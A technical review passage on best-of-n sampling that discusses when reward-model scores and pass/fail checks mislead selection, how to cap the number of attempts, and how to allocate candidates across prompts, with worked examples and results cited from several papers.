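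Gui and colleagues compared generators from different companies and found large differences in the *tail excess*, which is the average gold score of the highest-ranked candidates minus the average for all candidates. They used a reward model called Eurus to rank programs written for Python problems from MBPP+. The top eighth of Llama 3 8B's programs were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than its average program, while the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 12.7 points less often than its average. Going from the best n to 32 lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for Haiku's programs and 1.1 points for Llama's. The five other reward models that had a negative tail excess on these problems also did well with some generators and badly with others.

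The format of the proxy's input matters too. The one clear decline among the 16 mathematics curves came from a reward model called Tulu, when it scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Gui and colleagues then tried two other formats on the same answers, one with a placeholder in place of every question and one with each answer paired with the wrong question.

| What Tulu saw | Tail excess, top 1% | Best measured n | Drop from there to n = 256 (95% interval) |
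|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer alone | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| Placeholder and answer | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Wrong question and answer | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

Replacing the question with a placeholder caused no clear decline, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. In the answer-only format, the answer also took the place of the user's message in the chat template, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. A developer who changes the proxy's template should therefore calibrate again, as they would after changing the generator or reward model.

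### A test of held-out caps on 65 task and reward-model pairs

Gui and colleagues tested the whole procedure on PPE, a public dataset for evaluating reward models. It has 32 responses to each prompt from four language models, on five tasks: mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each task has about 500 prompts. Thirteen reward models scored every response, for 65 combinations of task and reward model.

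They divided the prompts for each pair into two halves. On one half, they computed the tail excess of the top four responses out of 32. If the excess was negative, they chose the best cap on n from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32. Otherwise they left n at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves.

Six of the 65 pairs had a negative tail excess over all their prompts, all on the programming task. In the table, rank accuracy measures how reliably the reward model ranks correct programs above wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance.

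| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Held-out gain of the cap over best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Starling 7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

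The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over all 65 pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.0019 to 0.0168. The six failing pairs account for essentially the whole improvement, since their average gain was 0.092, which comes to 0.0085 when spread over 65 pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, Gui and colleagues found clear gains for four of the six, but not for Skywork Llama 8B or InternLM2 1.8B.

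For four of the reward models, the best n was 1. A developer who finds this needs a different proxy, because selecting by this one makes the output worse at any n above 1. A simple check of rank accuracy also reveals the problem. All four models scored below 0.5, so they ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than the reverse.

Gui and colleagues compared how well different measurements predict which caps will help. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap clearly helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. The tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and plain rank accuracy 0.972. The interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that either is better. The cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 halves, which is very few for comparing two good predictors.

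Rank accuracy is therefore a reasonable first check, and a developer may already have it. But the developer needs gold scores by rank to find the value of n at which quality peaks. A reward model can also have good overall accuracy and a bad top percentile, as in some of the simulations in the previous section, although Gui and colleagues found no such case in PPE.

To check that the procedure can detect a bad proxy, they also included a score that favours longer responses. It had a negative tail excess on all five tasks, and capping n clearly helped on three of them. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain why failures were rare among the 13 reward models. This finding may not hold for newer systems, because all four generators date from 2024, and the test doesn't cover n above 32.

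Detecting the risk from proxy scores alone would avoid the need for gold scores. Gui and colleagues tried this with a measure of how widely the top scores were spread, but its AUC was 0.355, which is worse than guessing. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a different warning signal that also uses only proxy scores. It is designed for proxies whose scores form two separate groups, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The paper leaves open whether the signal works when wrong answers score higher on average, and the low rank accuracies in the table suggest that some of the worst failures in PPE may be of that kind.

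## Pass/fail checks that sometimes accept wrong answers

A unit-test suite or an answer checker passes or fails each candidate without ranking them. A system with such a check usually draws one candidate at a time and returns the first that passes. The developer has to decide how many failures to allow before the system stops.

Most checks have *false positives*, which are wrong candidates that pass. Without them, the only reason to give up would be the resources needed to try again. For example, one problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a program that also rounds each number down to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

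### One task at a time

Suppose that each attempt at a task produces a correct candidate that passes with probability p and a wrong candidate that passes with probability q. Otherwise the candidate fails and the system tries again. The first candidate to pass is correct with probability

p/(p+q).

This is the same on the first attempt as on the fiftieth, because every attempt has the same p and q. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, three quarters of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the developer allows. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. The chance of returning a correct answer within K attempts, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, also derives for mixtures of models, is

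p/(p+q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴷ).

It never falls as K grows, unlike the quality of a candidate chosen by a ranked score, which can peak and decline.

Rejecting correct candidates lowers p and therefore the ceiling p/(p+q). The default scorer for GSM8K in one common evaluation tool looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. It rejects many correct answers that use other wording, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025). When q is above zero, each new draw after such an error gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass. Stroebl and colleagues consider these errors less serious because the system can draw again, but that holds only when q is zero. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, 96% of accepted answers are right. If the check then rejects 70% of the correct candidates, p drops to 0.15 and 88% of accepted answers are right.

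Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −h, and giving up is worth 0. An accepted answer is then worth (p − hq)/(p + q) on average. If attempts are free, the system should keep trying until an answer passes when p is greater than hq, and shouldn't try at all when p is less than hq. For a single task with known p and q, it is never best to allow some attempts but cap their number.

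### Why a limit helps across many tasks

A limit is useful because the system doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.05. Let h = 1. An attempt at an easy task is worth 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49, and the task is still open after k failures with probability 0.49ᵏ. An attempt at a hard task is worth 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, and the task is still open with probability 0.94ᵏ. The value of attempt k + 1 is therefore half of

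0.49·0.49ᵏ − 0.04·0.94ᵏ.

This is 0.024 for the fourth attempt and −0.003 for the fifth, so four attempts are best even when attempts are free.

| Limit on attempts | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.0% | 71.5% | 0.225 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 10.1% | 41.9% | 0.380 |
| 10 | 52.8% | 20.2% | 27.0% | 0.326 |
| 50 | 57.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 0.162 |
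| None | 57.4% | 42.6% | 0% | 0.147 |

A candidate that passes on the first attempt is right 89% of the time, compared with 61% on the fourth attempt, 48% on the fifth and 19% on the tenth. The rate falls because most easy tasks pass early, and 93% of the tasks still open after four failures are hard. Someone who counted only right answers would miss this decline, because their number rises steadily down the table.

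Returning a candidate that is right with probability r is worth r − h(1 − r), where h is the harm from a wrong answer. This is positive only if r is above h/(1 + h). With h = 1 the threshold is 50%, so given the percentages above, the system should stop after the fourth attempt. A larger h raises the threshold and lowers the limit on attempts.

| Harm of a wrong answer | Best limit | Net value per task |
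|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.574 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.158 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When h is above 8.5, even a pass on the first attempt is too risky to use. When h is below 0.2, hard tasks are worth attempting indefinitely. Including a cost for each attempt lowers the limit on attempts further. With h = 1 and a cost of 0.03 per attempt, the best limit is three.

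### The evidence from HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect with models released in 2024 or earlier, including Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and used the benchmark's original tests as the check. The gold score came from HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to each task. For MBPP, they collected 50 programs per task and took the gold score from its extended version, MBPP+.

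One experiment on HumanEval tested limits of up to 200 attempts. The reward was 1 if the first program to pass was correct, 0 if nothing passed, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 was subtracted if the first program to pass was wrong. Rewards were averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs. The limit with the highest average reward was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

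The reason was the same as in the worked example. Tasks fell mostly into two groups, those a model nearly always solved and those it nearly always failed, and late passes came mainly from the second group. For Llama 3.1 70B, false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts. They rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limits on attempts were much higher for those models, especially when the harm was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

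They also fitted a model with two kinds of task to Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, regardless of difficulty. Hard tasks still have a much larger q, 0.22 compared with 0.03, because so many more of their programs are wrong. With these figures the best limit is three attempts at a harm of 0.7, two at a harm of 1 and one at a harm of 2. (Their printed formula weights each attempt by the updated shares of easy and hard tasks instead of the original shares. This changes the size of each attempt's value but not its sign, so the best limit is unaffected.)

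Weaker models' programs were also more likely to be wrong when they passed the original tests. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if its passing programs are right less often than the strong model's single attempts. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

### What later work changes

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval and MBPP programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and ran 80,403 more programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. He measured a different rate from theirs, although he presents his result as a replication. He reported the share of wrong programs that pass, which is higher for stronger models, rising on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had reported the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models.

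A strong model's wrong programs can pass more often than a weak model's even though more of its passing programs are correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs but they are harder to catch. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is correct 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are correct. A developer who switches to a stronger model should measure the false-positive rate q again, because the old value will be too low.

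The extended tests are also an imperfect gold score. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined programs that small models wrote during training on MBPP and that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. An audit confirmed that 48% of these programs were wrong in the main experiment, and 45% and 63% for two other model families. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 57 MBPP+ tasks whose tests looked faulty or inconsistent, so they may have mislabeled a smaller share of programs, but some of their false positives were probably acceptable programs.

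The best limit on attempts depends heavily on how many of the apparent false positives are really correct. If half of those in the worked example were correct, p on hard tasks would be 0.035 and q would be 0.025. There would then be no reason to limit attempts with a harm of 1, and the best limit with a harm of 2 would be six instead of three. A developer should have someone read a sample of the supposed false positives before adopting a low limit.

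### Checks written by a model

Many tasks come without tests, so the system asks a model to write them. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open how model-written ones would compare. Later studies have found that model-written tests accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models write test suites for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in one go, without extended reasoning. The suites passed only 19 to 42% of correct programs, often because they tested for requirements that weren't in the task. Letting the models reason first gave mixed results. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), 35 to 73% of individual generated tests were valid, depending on the model and benchmark.

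Errors that the tests share with the candidates are more dangerous, because they increase q. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that generated assertions can agree with faulty code. In *Verification Trap* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues deliberately caused such shared errors by adding a misleading sentence to each problem description. A model then wrote 64 programs for each problem and the tests for choosing among them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the added sentence reduced the share of problems for which the chosen program was correct from 86% to 72%. The share with at least one correct program among the 64 fell less, from 91% to 84%.

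The misleading sentence made the model write fewer tests that could expose the mistake. When He and colleagues kept the same programs but removed the sentence from the test-writing prompt, the system passed over correct programs less often. Adding more tests or programs from the same process helped only a little, while checks that didn't rely on the misleading sentence helped more. A developer should therefore base the tests on a different source from the candidates, such as examples supplied by the customer or the behaviour of an existing program.

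### Choosing what to do after repeated failures

The simplest policy is to *abstain*, which means returning no answer after K failures. The developer can choose K from a calibration set with N candidates per task. If c of a task's candidates are correct and pass, w are wrong and pass, and the remaining F fail, the average reward for that task with a limit of K is

(c − hw)/(c + w) · (1 − C(F, K)/C(N, K)),

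where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reward is zero if nothing passes. The best K is where the average over tasks is highest, and as with any estimated peak, the developer should test it on other tasks.

Abstaining also frees attempts for other tasks. Each failure is evidence that the model can't solve a task, so Bae (2026, *Give Up to Get More*) moves a shared budget towards tasks that still look solvable. The gain almost disappears when 5% of wrong candidates pass the check.

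If the check produces a score, the system can require a higher score after more attempts. Rho and Lee tested this in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), using a small model that continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier that provided the gold score. Their reward model wrongly approved the result for 104 prompts with one draw and for 210 with the best of 32. They then drew up to two batches of 16, raised the passing score for the second batch, and let the system abstain. This reduced wrong approvals to 63, while the average gold score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

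A strict threshold can be a mistake when few attempts are available. In Iyengar's data on repairing software issues, rejecting patches that a model rated below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved with a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the threshold removed correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. His method used no threshold with one attempt, a low threshold with two, and a higher threshold with four or more. He gave no credit for avoiding wrong patches, so a threshold may be worthwhile even with one attempt if wrong patches do harm.

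#### Strengthening the check

In the worked example, halving q for both kinds of task raises the best limit from four attempts to six when the harm is 1, and raises the net value from 0.380 to 0.442. If q on hard tasks fell below 0.01, the limit would be unnecessary. But a stricter check improves accuracy only if it reduces q by a larger factor than it reduces p.

Asking more judges doesn't always meet this condition. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a language model with the majority of nine. On MATH-500, the majority approved 5.2% more wrong answers and only 2.6% more correct ones, because a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judge models. On GPQA's science questions, the majority approved 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. With 64 candidates, using the majority raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

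Chen and colleagues discarded any generated test suite that failed a program known to be correct. This left only 5 to 39% of the suites, and those failed at most 5% of correct programs. Running the known program to correct the tests' expected outputs yielded 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. Both methods work when the task is to rewrite or speed up existing code, but a new task usually has no correct program to run.

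When almost no attempts pass, the developer should inspect the check before allowing more. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in the checks for a set of coding tasks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

#### Requiring two candidates to agree

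Another option is to wait until two programs pass, then compare their outputs on new inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example in which two programs passed a benchmark's tests but gave different outputs on a generated input, revealing that one was wrong.

Suppose correct programs always agree with each other and never with wrong ones. Requiring the first two passing programs to agree then makes the answer more reliable only if two wrong programs agree with probability less than p/q, which is 0.2 for the hard tasks in the worked example. For those tasks, the share of returned answers that are right rises from 17% to 29% if wrong programs agree one time in ten, but falls to 4% if they all make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore most useful when the programs come from different models or prompts and fail in different ways.

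#### Sending late passes to a reviewer

A reviewer can also check only the passes that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches every error and each review lowers the net value by 0.3, with h = 1. Review is then the best option when the chance that the candidate is right is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above that range it is better to return the candidate unchecked, and below it, to give up. In the worked example, the system should return passes from the first three attempts directly, send passes from attempts four to six to the reviewer, and then stop. This raises the net value from 0.380 to 0.393, a smaller gain than from halving q.

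## Giving different prompts different numbers of candidates

A single limit on the number of candidates is a compromise between easy prompts, where the first or second candidate is usually good enough, and harder prompts, which need many attempts. A system that can estimate difficulty can generate fewer candidates for easy prompts and more for hard ones. A per-prompt stopping threshold does this for each prompt separately. When many prompts share a fixed budget, the system also has to decide which prompt should get the next candidate.

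### The greedy rule

Suppose that each candidate for a prompt is correct with probability p, and that the system always recognises a correct one. Candidate k + 1 matters only if the first k are all wrong, so it raises the chance of solving the prompt by

(1 − p)ᵏ·p.

The *greedy rule* gives each draw to the prompt where it adds the most. The table shows what each successive draw adds for two prompts, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, that share a budget of ten draws.

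| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.053 |

The ten largest numbers are the first four in the top row and the first six in the bottom row, so the prompts get four and six draws. The expected number of solved prompts is then 1.406, compared with 1.378 for five draws each. A third prompt with p = 0.001 would get none of the ten draws, because its first draw adds only 0.001. It would get its first draw only after the other two prompts had received 53 between them.

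No other allocation can do better than the greedy rule. The total gain from any allocation of ten draws is the sum of ten numbers from the table, and the greedy rule picks the ten largest. It can always do so because the numbers shrink along each row, so it never has to take a smaller gain before a larger one. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) proves that with graded scores, too, each further draw raises the expected best score by no more than the one before, provided the score distribution has a finite mean.

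With many prompts, the greedy rule amounts to using the same cutoff for every prompt. The system draws candidates for each prompt until the next one would add less than the cutoff. A larger budget means a lower cutoff.

| Success probability p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws at a cutoff of 0.02 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Draws at a cutoff of 0.002 | 3 | 8 | 38 | 63 | 161 | 0 |

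Prompts of middling difficulty, which the model can solve but only with several attempts, get the most draws. When the cutoff is small, the prompts that get the most have p at about 2.7 times the cutoff. Which prompts count as middling therefore depends on the budget. At a cutoff of 0.02, a prompt with p = 0.01 gets no draws, while at 0.002 it gets more than any other prompt in the table.

The table also shows how much the rule depends on knowing p. If the system estimates p as 0.01 when p is really zero, it wastes 161 draws.

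### Predicting difficulty before drawing

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict p from the prompt alone. Its input is the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which the language model computes anyway before answering. To get training data for mathematics, they generated 128 answers to each problem and recorded the share that were correct. For chat, where quality is a matter of degree, the small model estimates how much each successive candidate will add to the best reward-model score.

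They then allocated draws in two ways. The online version collects a batch of prompts and applies the greedy rule to the predictions. The offline version sorts a held-out set of prompts into bins by predicted difficulty and finds the best number of draws for each bin. Each new prompt then gets the number of draws for its bin, so the system doesn't have to wait for a batch.

On mathematics and code, Damani and colleagues matched the results of an even split with up to 50% fewer draws. On chat, the saving was at most 10%. Even perfect predictions would have saved only 15 to 25% on chat, because most prompts gained about equally from extra candidates. When the researchers kept only the prompts with the most and least varied rewards, the saving rose to between 25 and 40%. A developer can therefore check whether adaptive allocation is worth building by measuring how much the gain from extra candidates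 varies between prompts.

The results for mathematics and code assume a perfect check, since Damani and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any candidate was correct. They also found the kind of failure shown in the table above. The model could never solve about half of the programming problems, but the predictor sometimes estimated their success rate at 1% instead of zero. With large budgets, the online version gave these problems so many candidates that it did worse than an even split. The offline version avoided this because it grouped the impossible problems in a bin with the nearly impossible ones and gave the whole bin few candidates.

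Errors in the training labels can cause the opposite mistake. The first answer checker for the mathematics problems rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format, such as 25/2 when the reference answer was 12.5. Some easy problems therefore looked impossible, so the online version gave them very few draws. Damani and colleagues added a language model to recheck the rejected answers.

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its predictor during reinforcement learning, when the system is already generating and checking many answers, so training it takes less extra computation. Using the predictor afterwards to decide how many candidates each prompt gets reduced the computation for generation by up to 36.4% without lowering accuracy, or raised accuracy by up to 3.2% with a fixed amount of computation.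 *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) predicts the accuracy of several methods, including best-of-n and majority voting, at various numbers of candidates. For each prompt, its system subtracts penalties for tokens and waiting time, then uses the option with the highest remaining value.

### Probing with a first batch

The system can also learn how difficult a prompt is by drawing a few candidates for it. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, whose success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and a budget of 50 draws. Splitting the draws evenly solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing ten candidates for each prompt and giving the remaining 30 to whichever is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87. If the probabilities were known in advance, the greedy rule would use two draws on the first prompt and 48 on the second and solve 1.91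 on average, so having to learn the probabilities lowers the average by 0.04.

Their algorithm, AdaBoN, extends this to graded scores:

1. Draw the same number of candidates, d, for every prompt in the batch and score them with the reward model.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve on each observed score and averaging the curves.
3. Simulate further draws from this estimate to find how much each would add to the best score so far.
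4. Allocate the remaining draws by the greedy rule and generate them all at once.

The method needs no training, and the user waits for only two rounds of generation. Raman and colleagues tested it with 12 combinations of language model and reward model, on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 draws per prompt. On prompts from AlpacaEval, AdaBoN had a higher total reward for the batch than an even split in 54 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the combination, with ties counted as half. It did about as well as an even split that used 20% more draws.

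The gains were modest, partly because AdaBoN spent 90 of every 120 draws on the first round, leaving only a quarter of the budget to reallocate. Larger batches gave it more room to move draws between prompts, and its win rate rose as the batch grew from three prompts to 20. The experiments measured only the reward-model score, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers. Raman and colleagues also didn't compare AdaBoN directly with Damani and colleagues' trained predictor.

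When candidates either pass or fail, a small probe can't distinguish a hard prompt from an impossible one. A prompt whose candidates each pass with probability 0.1 fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Suppose half the prompts are like this and the other half are impossible. After eight failures, the chance that a prompt is solvable is 30%, so the next draw raises the chance of solving it by 0.030 on average. If the system stops when this expected gain falls below 0.02, it should give up after 14 failures. It then wastes 14 draws on every impossible prompt, far fewer than the maximum it might otherwise use.

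Another option for the leftover prompts is to change how the model generates its answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) argues that more independent draws will rarely solve a problem that the first round left unsolved. Its method adds solved examples of similar problems to the prompt before trying again. In a preliminary test on 198 science questions, showing the model similar questions raised the share with at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 85.9% to 87.9%, a difference of only four questions. The paper also used the true answers to decide which questions were solved.

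### Letting the model judge its own draft

A reward model's score ranks answers but doesn't measure whether the language model could do better on the same prompt. Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained a language model to predict this itself. At the end of an answer, or partway through, the system appends the question "Would you do better if you started over?" and reads the probability that the model assigns to "No". This requires one extra token and doesn't require a separate model to process the answer again.

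The training data consisted of about 30,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, judged by an existing reward model. Manvi and colleagues trained Llama to output "No" for answers that won or tied and "Yes" for those that lost. They also included answers cut off at random points, so that it learned to judge unfinished ones. Ties matter because two answers from one model are often equally good. If 40% of pairs tie, a second answer is clearly better only 30% of the time, so most prompts don't need one.

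With 16 candidates for every prompt, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 21% to 34%. Manvi and colleagues got 74% of that improvement with an average of 1.2 candidates per prompt, and 84% with 1.9. Their method also varied how random the sampling was, so better allocation may not explain the whole result. In a separate test, they stopped three quarters of the candidates early, which saved 56% of the tokens with very little loss of quality.

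The language model learned its judgements from a reward model, so it can also learn that model's mistakes. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model may learn to restart a good short answer. With *ZIP-RC*, a more recent method, the model predicts its eventual reward and remaining computation as it generates.

### Using a calibrated success rate

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Some systems treat its score as the probability that the model will eventually reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use this probability, p, to choose the number of candidates. To have at least one correct candidate with probability C, the system needs

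n = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.9, this is 4 candidates at p = 0.5 and 22 at p = 0.1.

The formula requires an accurate p. Park and colleagues found that even the best process reward models tend to overestimate it, especially for weak language models and difficult, unfamiliar problems. If the score is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, the system draws four candidates and has a 34% chance of getting a correct one, instead of the intended 90%. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict a range for p, and used a value near the bottom of the range to choose n.

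Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate the whole distribution of p. They choose the smallest n for which the chance of success, averaged over that distribution, reaches the target. Uncertainty about p can greatly increase the number of candidates needed. If p is known to be 0.3, seven candidates are enough for a 90% chance of success. If p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, its average is still 0.3, but reaching 90% takes 32 candidates.

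Ma and colleagues found that, without calibration, the scores fell in such a narrow range that almost every problem got the same number of candidates. After calibration, the number varied widely from problem to problem, and accuracy rose steadily with the average number drawn. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two best models came close to their highest accuracy with about a tenth of the 64-candidate maximum.

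Calibration carried over poorly to harder problems. For solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.19 to 0.03 on MATH-500, though that set includes problems used to fit the calibration. On AIME, a harder competition not used in the fitting, the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.42, which is still too large to set n reliably. Ma and colleagues also note that they estimated the true success rates from only eight completions per partial solution. A true rate of 5% would be estimated as zero about two thirds of the time.

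A success target can also give nearly impossible prompts many more draws than the greedy rule does. Take three prompts with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, a target of 90% and a maximum of 64. The formula gives them 4, 22 and 64 draws, and the expected number of solved prompts is 1.90. With the same 90 draws, the greedy rule would give them 10, 45 and 35, and the expected number solved would be 2.02. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the maximum to the hardest problems may be too optimistic, and suggest declining to answer or switching to a stronger model.

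Accuracy alone may not show whether a system is wasting draws in this way. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Ma and colleagues tested, solved almost none of the AIME problems at any setting, so its accuracy curve would be flat whether or not draws were wasted. They interpret the flat curve as a sign that their method recognises impossible problems and doesn't oversample them, but their printed rule gives the maximum number of draws to any problem that can't reach the target. A developer should check how many draws go to problems that the system never solves.

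### Hard prompts and unreliable scores

The methods so far give more candidates to prompts where correct answers are rare, but a high proxy score is also the weakest evidence of correctness on those prompts. As with pass/fail checks, wrong candidates make up more of the high scorers on hard prompts, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. If 50% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones get a very high score, a candidate with that score is correct 98% of the time when p = 0.5 but only 34% of the time when p = 0.01.

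Real scorers may also make more errors on hard prompts. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses reasoning tools, a search method and the amount of search for each mathematics problem. A process reward model guides the search and picks the final answer. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 43.8% for a single direct answer to 65.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 71.2% to 81.4% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains were large at the first four difficulty levels and smaller at the fifth. Bilal and colleagues attribute this to less reliable scoring at the fifth level, where the reward model may give a higher score to a wrong solution whose individual steps look correct.

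Comparing the adaptive system with a single answer overstates its advantage. In the paper's tests with Qwen, several fixed settings matched its 81.4% accuracy, so the system wastes less generation than a well-chosen fixed setting but is no more accurate. On AIME 2024, widening one type of search first raised accuracy from 6.7% to 10% and then lowered it to 3.3%. This fits the idea that more search can hurt when scoring is poor, but the drop was only from three solved problems to one, out of 30, in a single run.

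Allocating by expected gains in the proxy score can even send candidates to the wrong prompts. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus normal noise, as in the earlier model, and the gold scores for each of two prompts have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is perfect for the first prompt and has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold score for the second. Noise makes the second prompt's proxy scores twice as spread out, so each extra candidate seems to add twice as much there as it would for the first prompt, when it actually adds half as much to the gold score.

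| Basis for allocating 24 draws | Accurately scored prompt | Noisily scored prompt | Total gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gains | 9 | 15 | 2.35 |
| Even split | 12 | 12 | 2.44 |
| Gold gains | 15 | 9 | 2.48 |

AdaBoN uses only proxy scores, so it can make this mistake. To avoid it, a system can estimate how much each group of prompts gains in gold score and apply the greedy rule to those estimates. Unlike proxy gains, gold gains can become negative. When no prompt would gain from another candidate, the system should leave the rest of the budget unused.

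### Separate caps for groups of prompts

Estimating a gold curve for every individual prompt would take far too many gold scores, but a developer can do it for a few groups and give each group its own cap. Suppose that half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that the average gold score of best-of-n is

easy: 0.5 + 0.4·n/(n+1) − 0.4·n/(n+1000)

hard: 0.1 + 0.4·n/(n+1) − 0.4·n/(n+10).

The scorer overrates only the very highest-ranked candidates on easy prompts, but a much larger share on hard ones. Quality therefore peaks at n = 32 for easy prompts and at n = 3 for hard ones. The average over all prompts has a single smooth peak at n = 6, so you can't tell from the average curve that six is too few for easy prompts and too many for hard ones.

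| Candidates per easy prompt | Candidates per hard prompt | Average per prompt | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.515 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.582 |
| 32 | 3 | 17.5 | 0.592 |

Moving candidates from easy prompts to hard ones lowers the average gold score, and moving them the other way raises it. With a penalty of 0.005 per candidate, the best caps are 8 for easy prompts and 3 for hard ones. The gold score won't always peak at fewer candidates for hard prompts. If the scorer were equally reliable on both groups, it could well be better to give hard prompts more candidates. You need gold scores to find out which case applies.

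The system has to assign each new prompt to a group without knowing the right answer. It could use the type of task, the predicted success rate or the results of a first batch. A group such as "prompts where no candidate is correct" is useful for analysing failures, but a live system can't identify its members. The developer should test the groups on held-out prompts, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will find groups whose peaks differ by chance.

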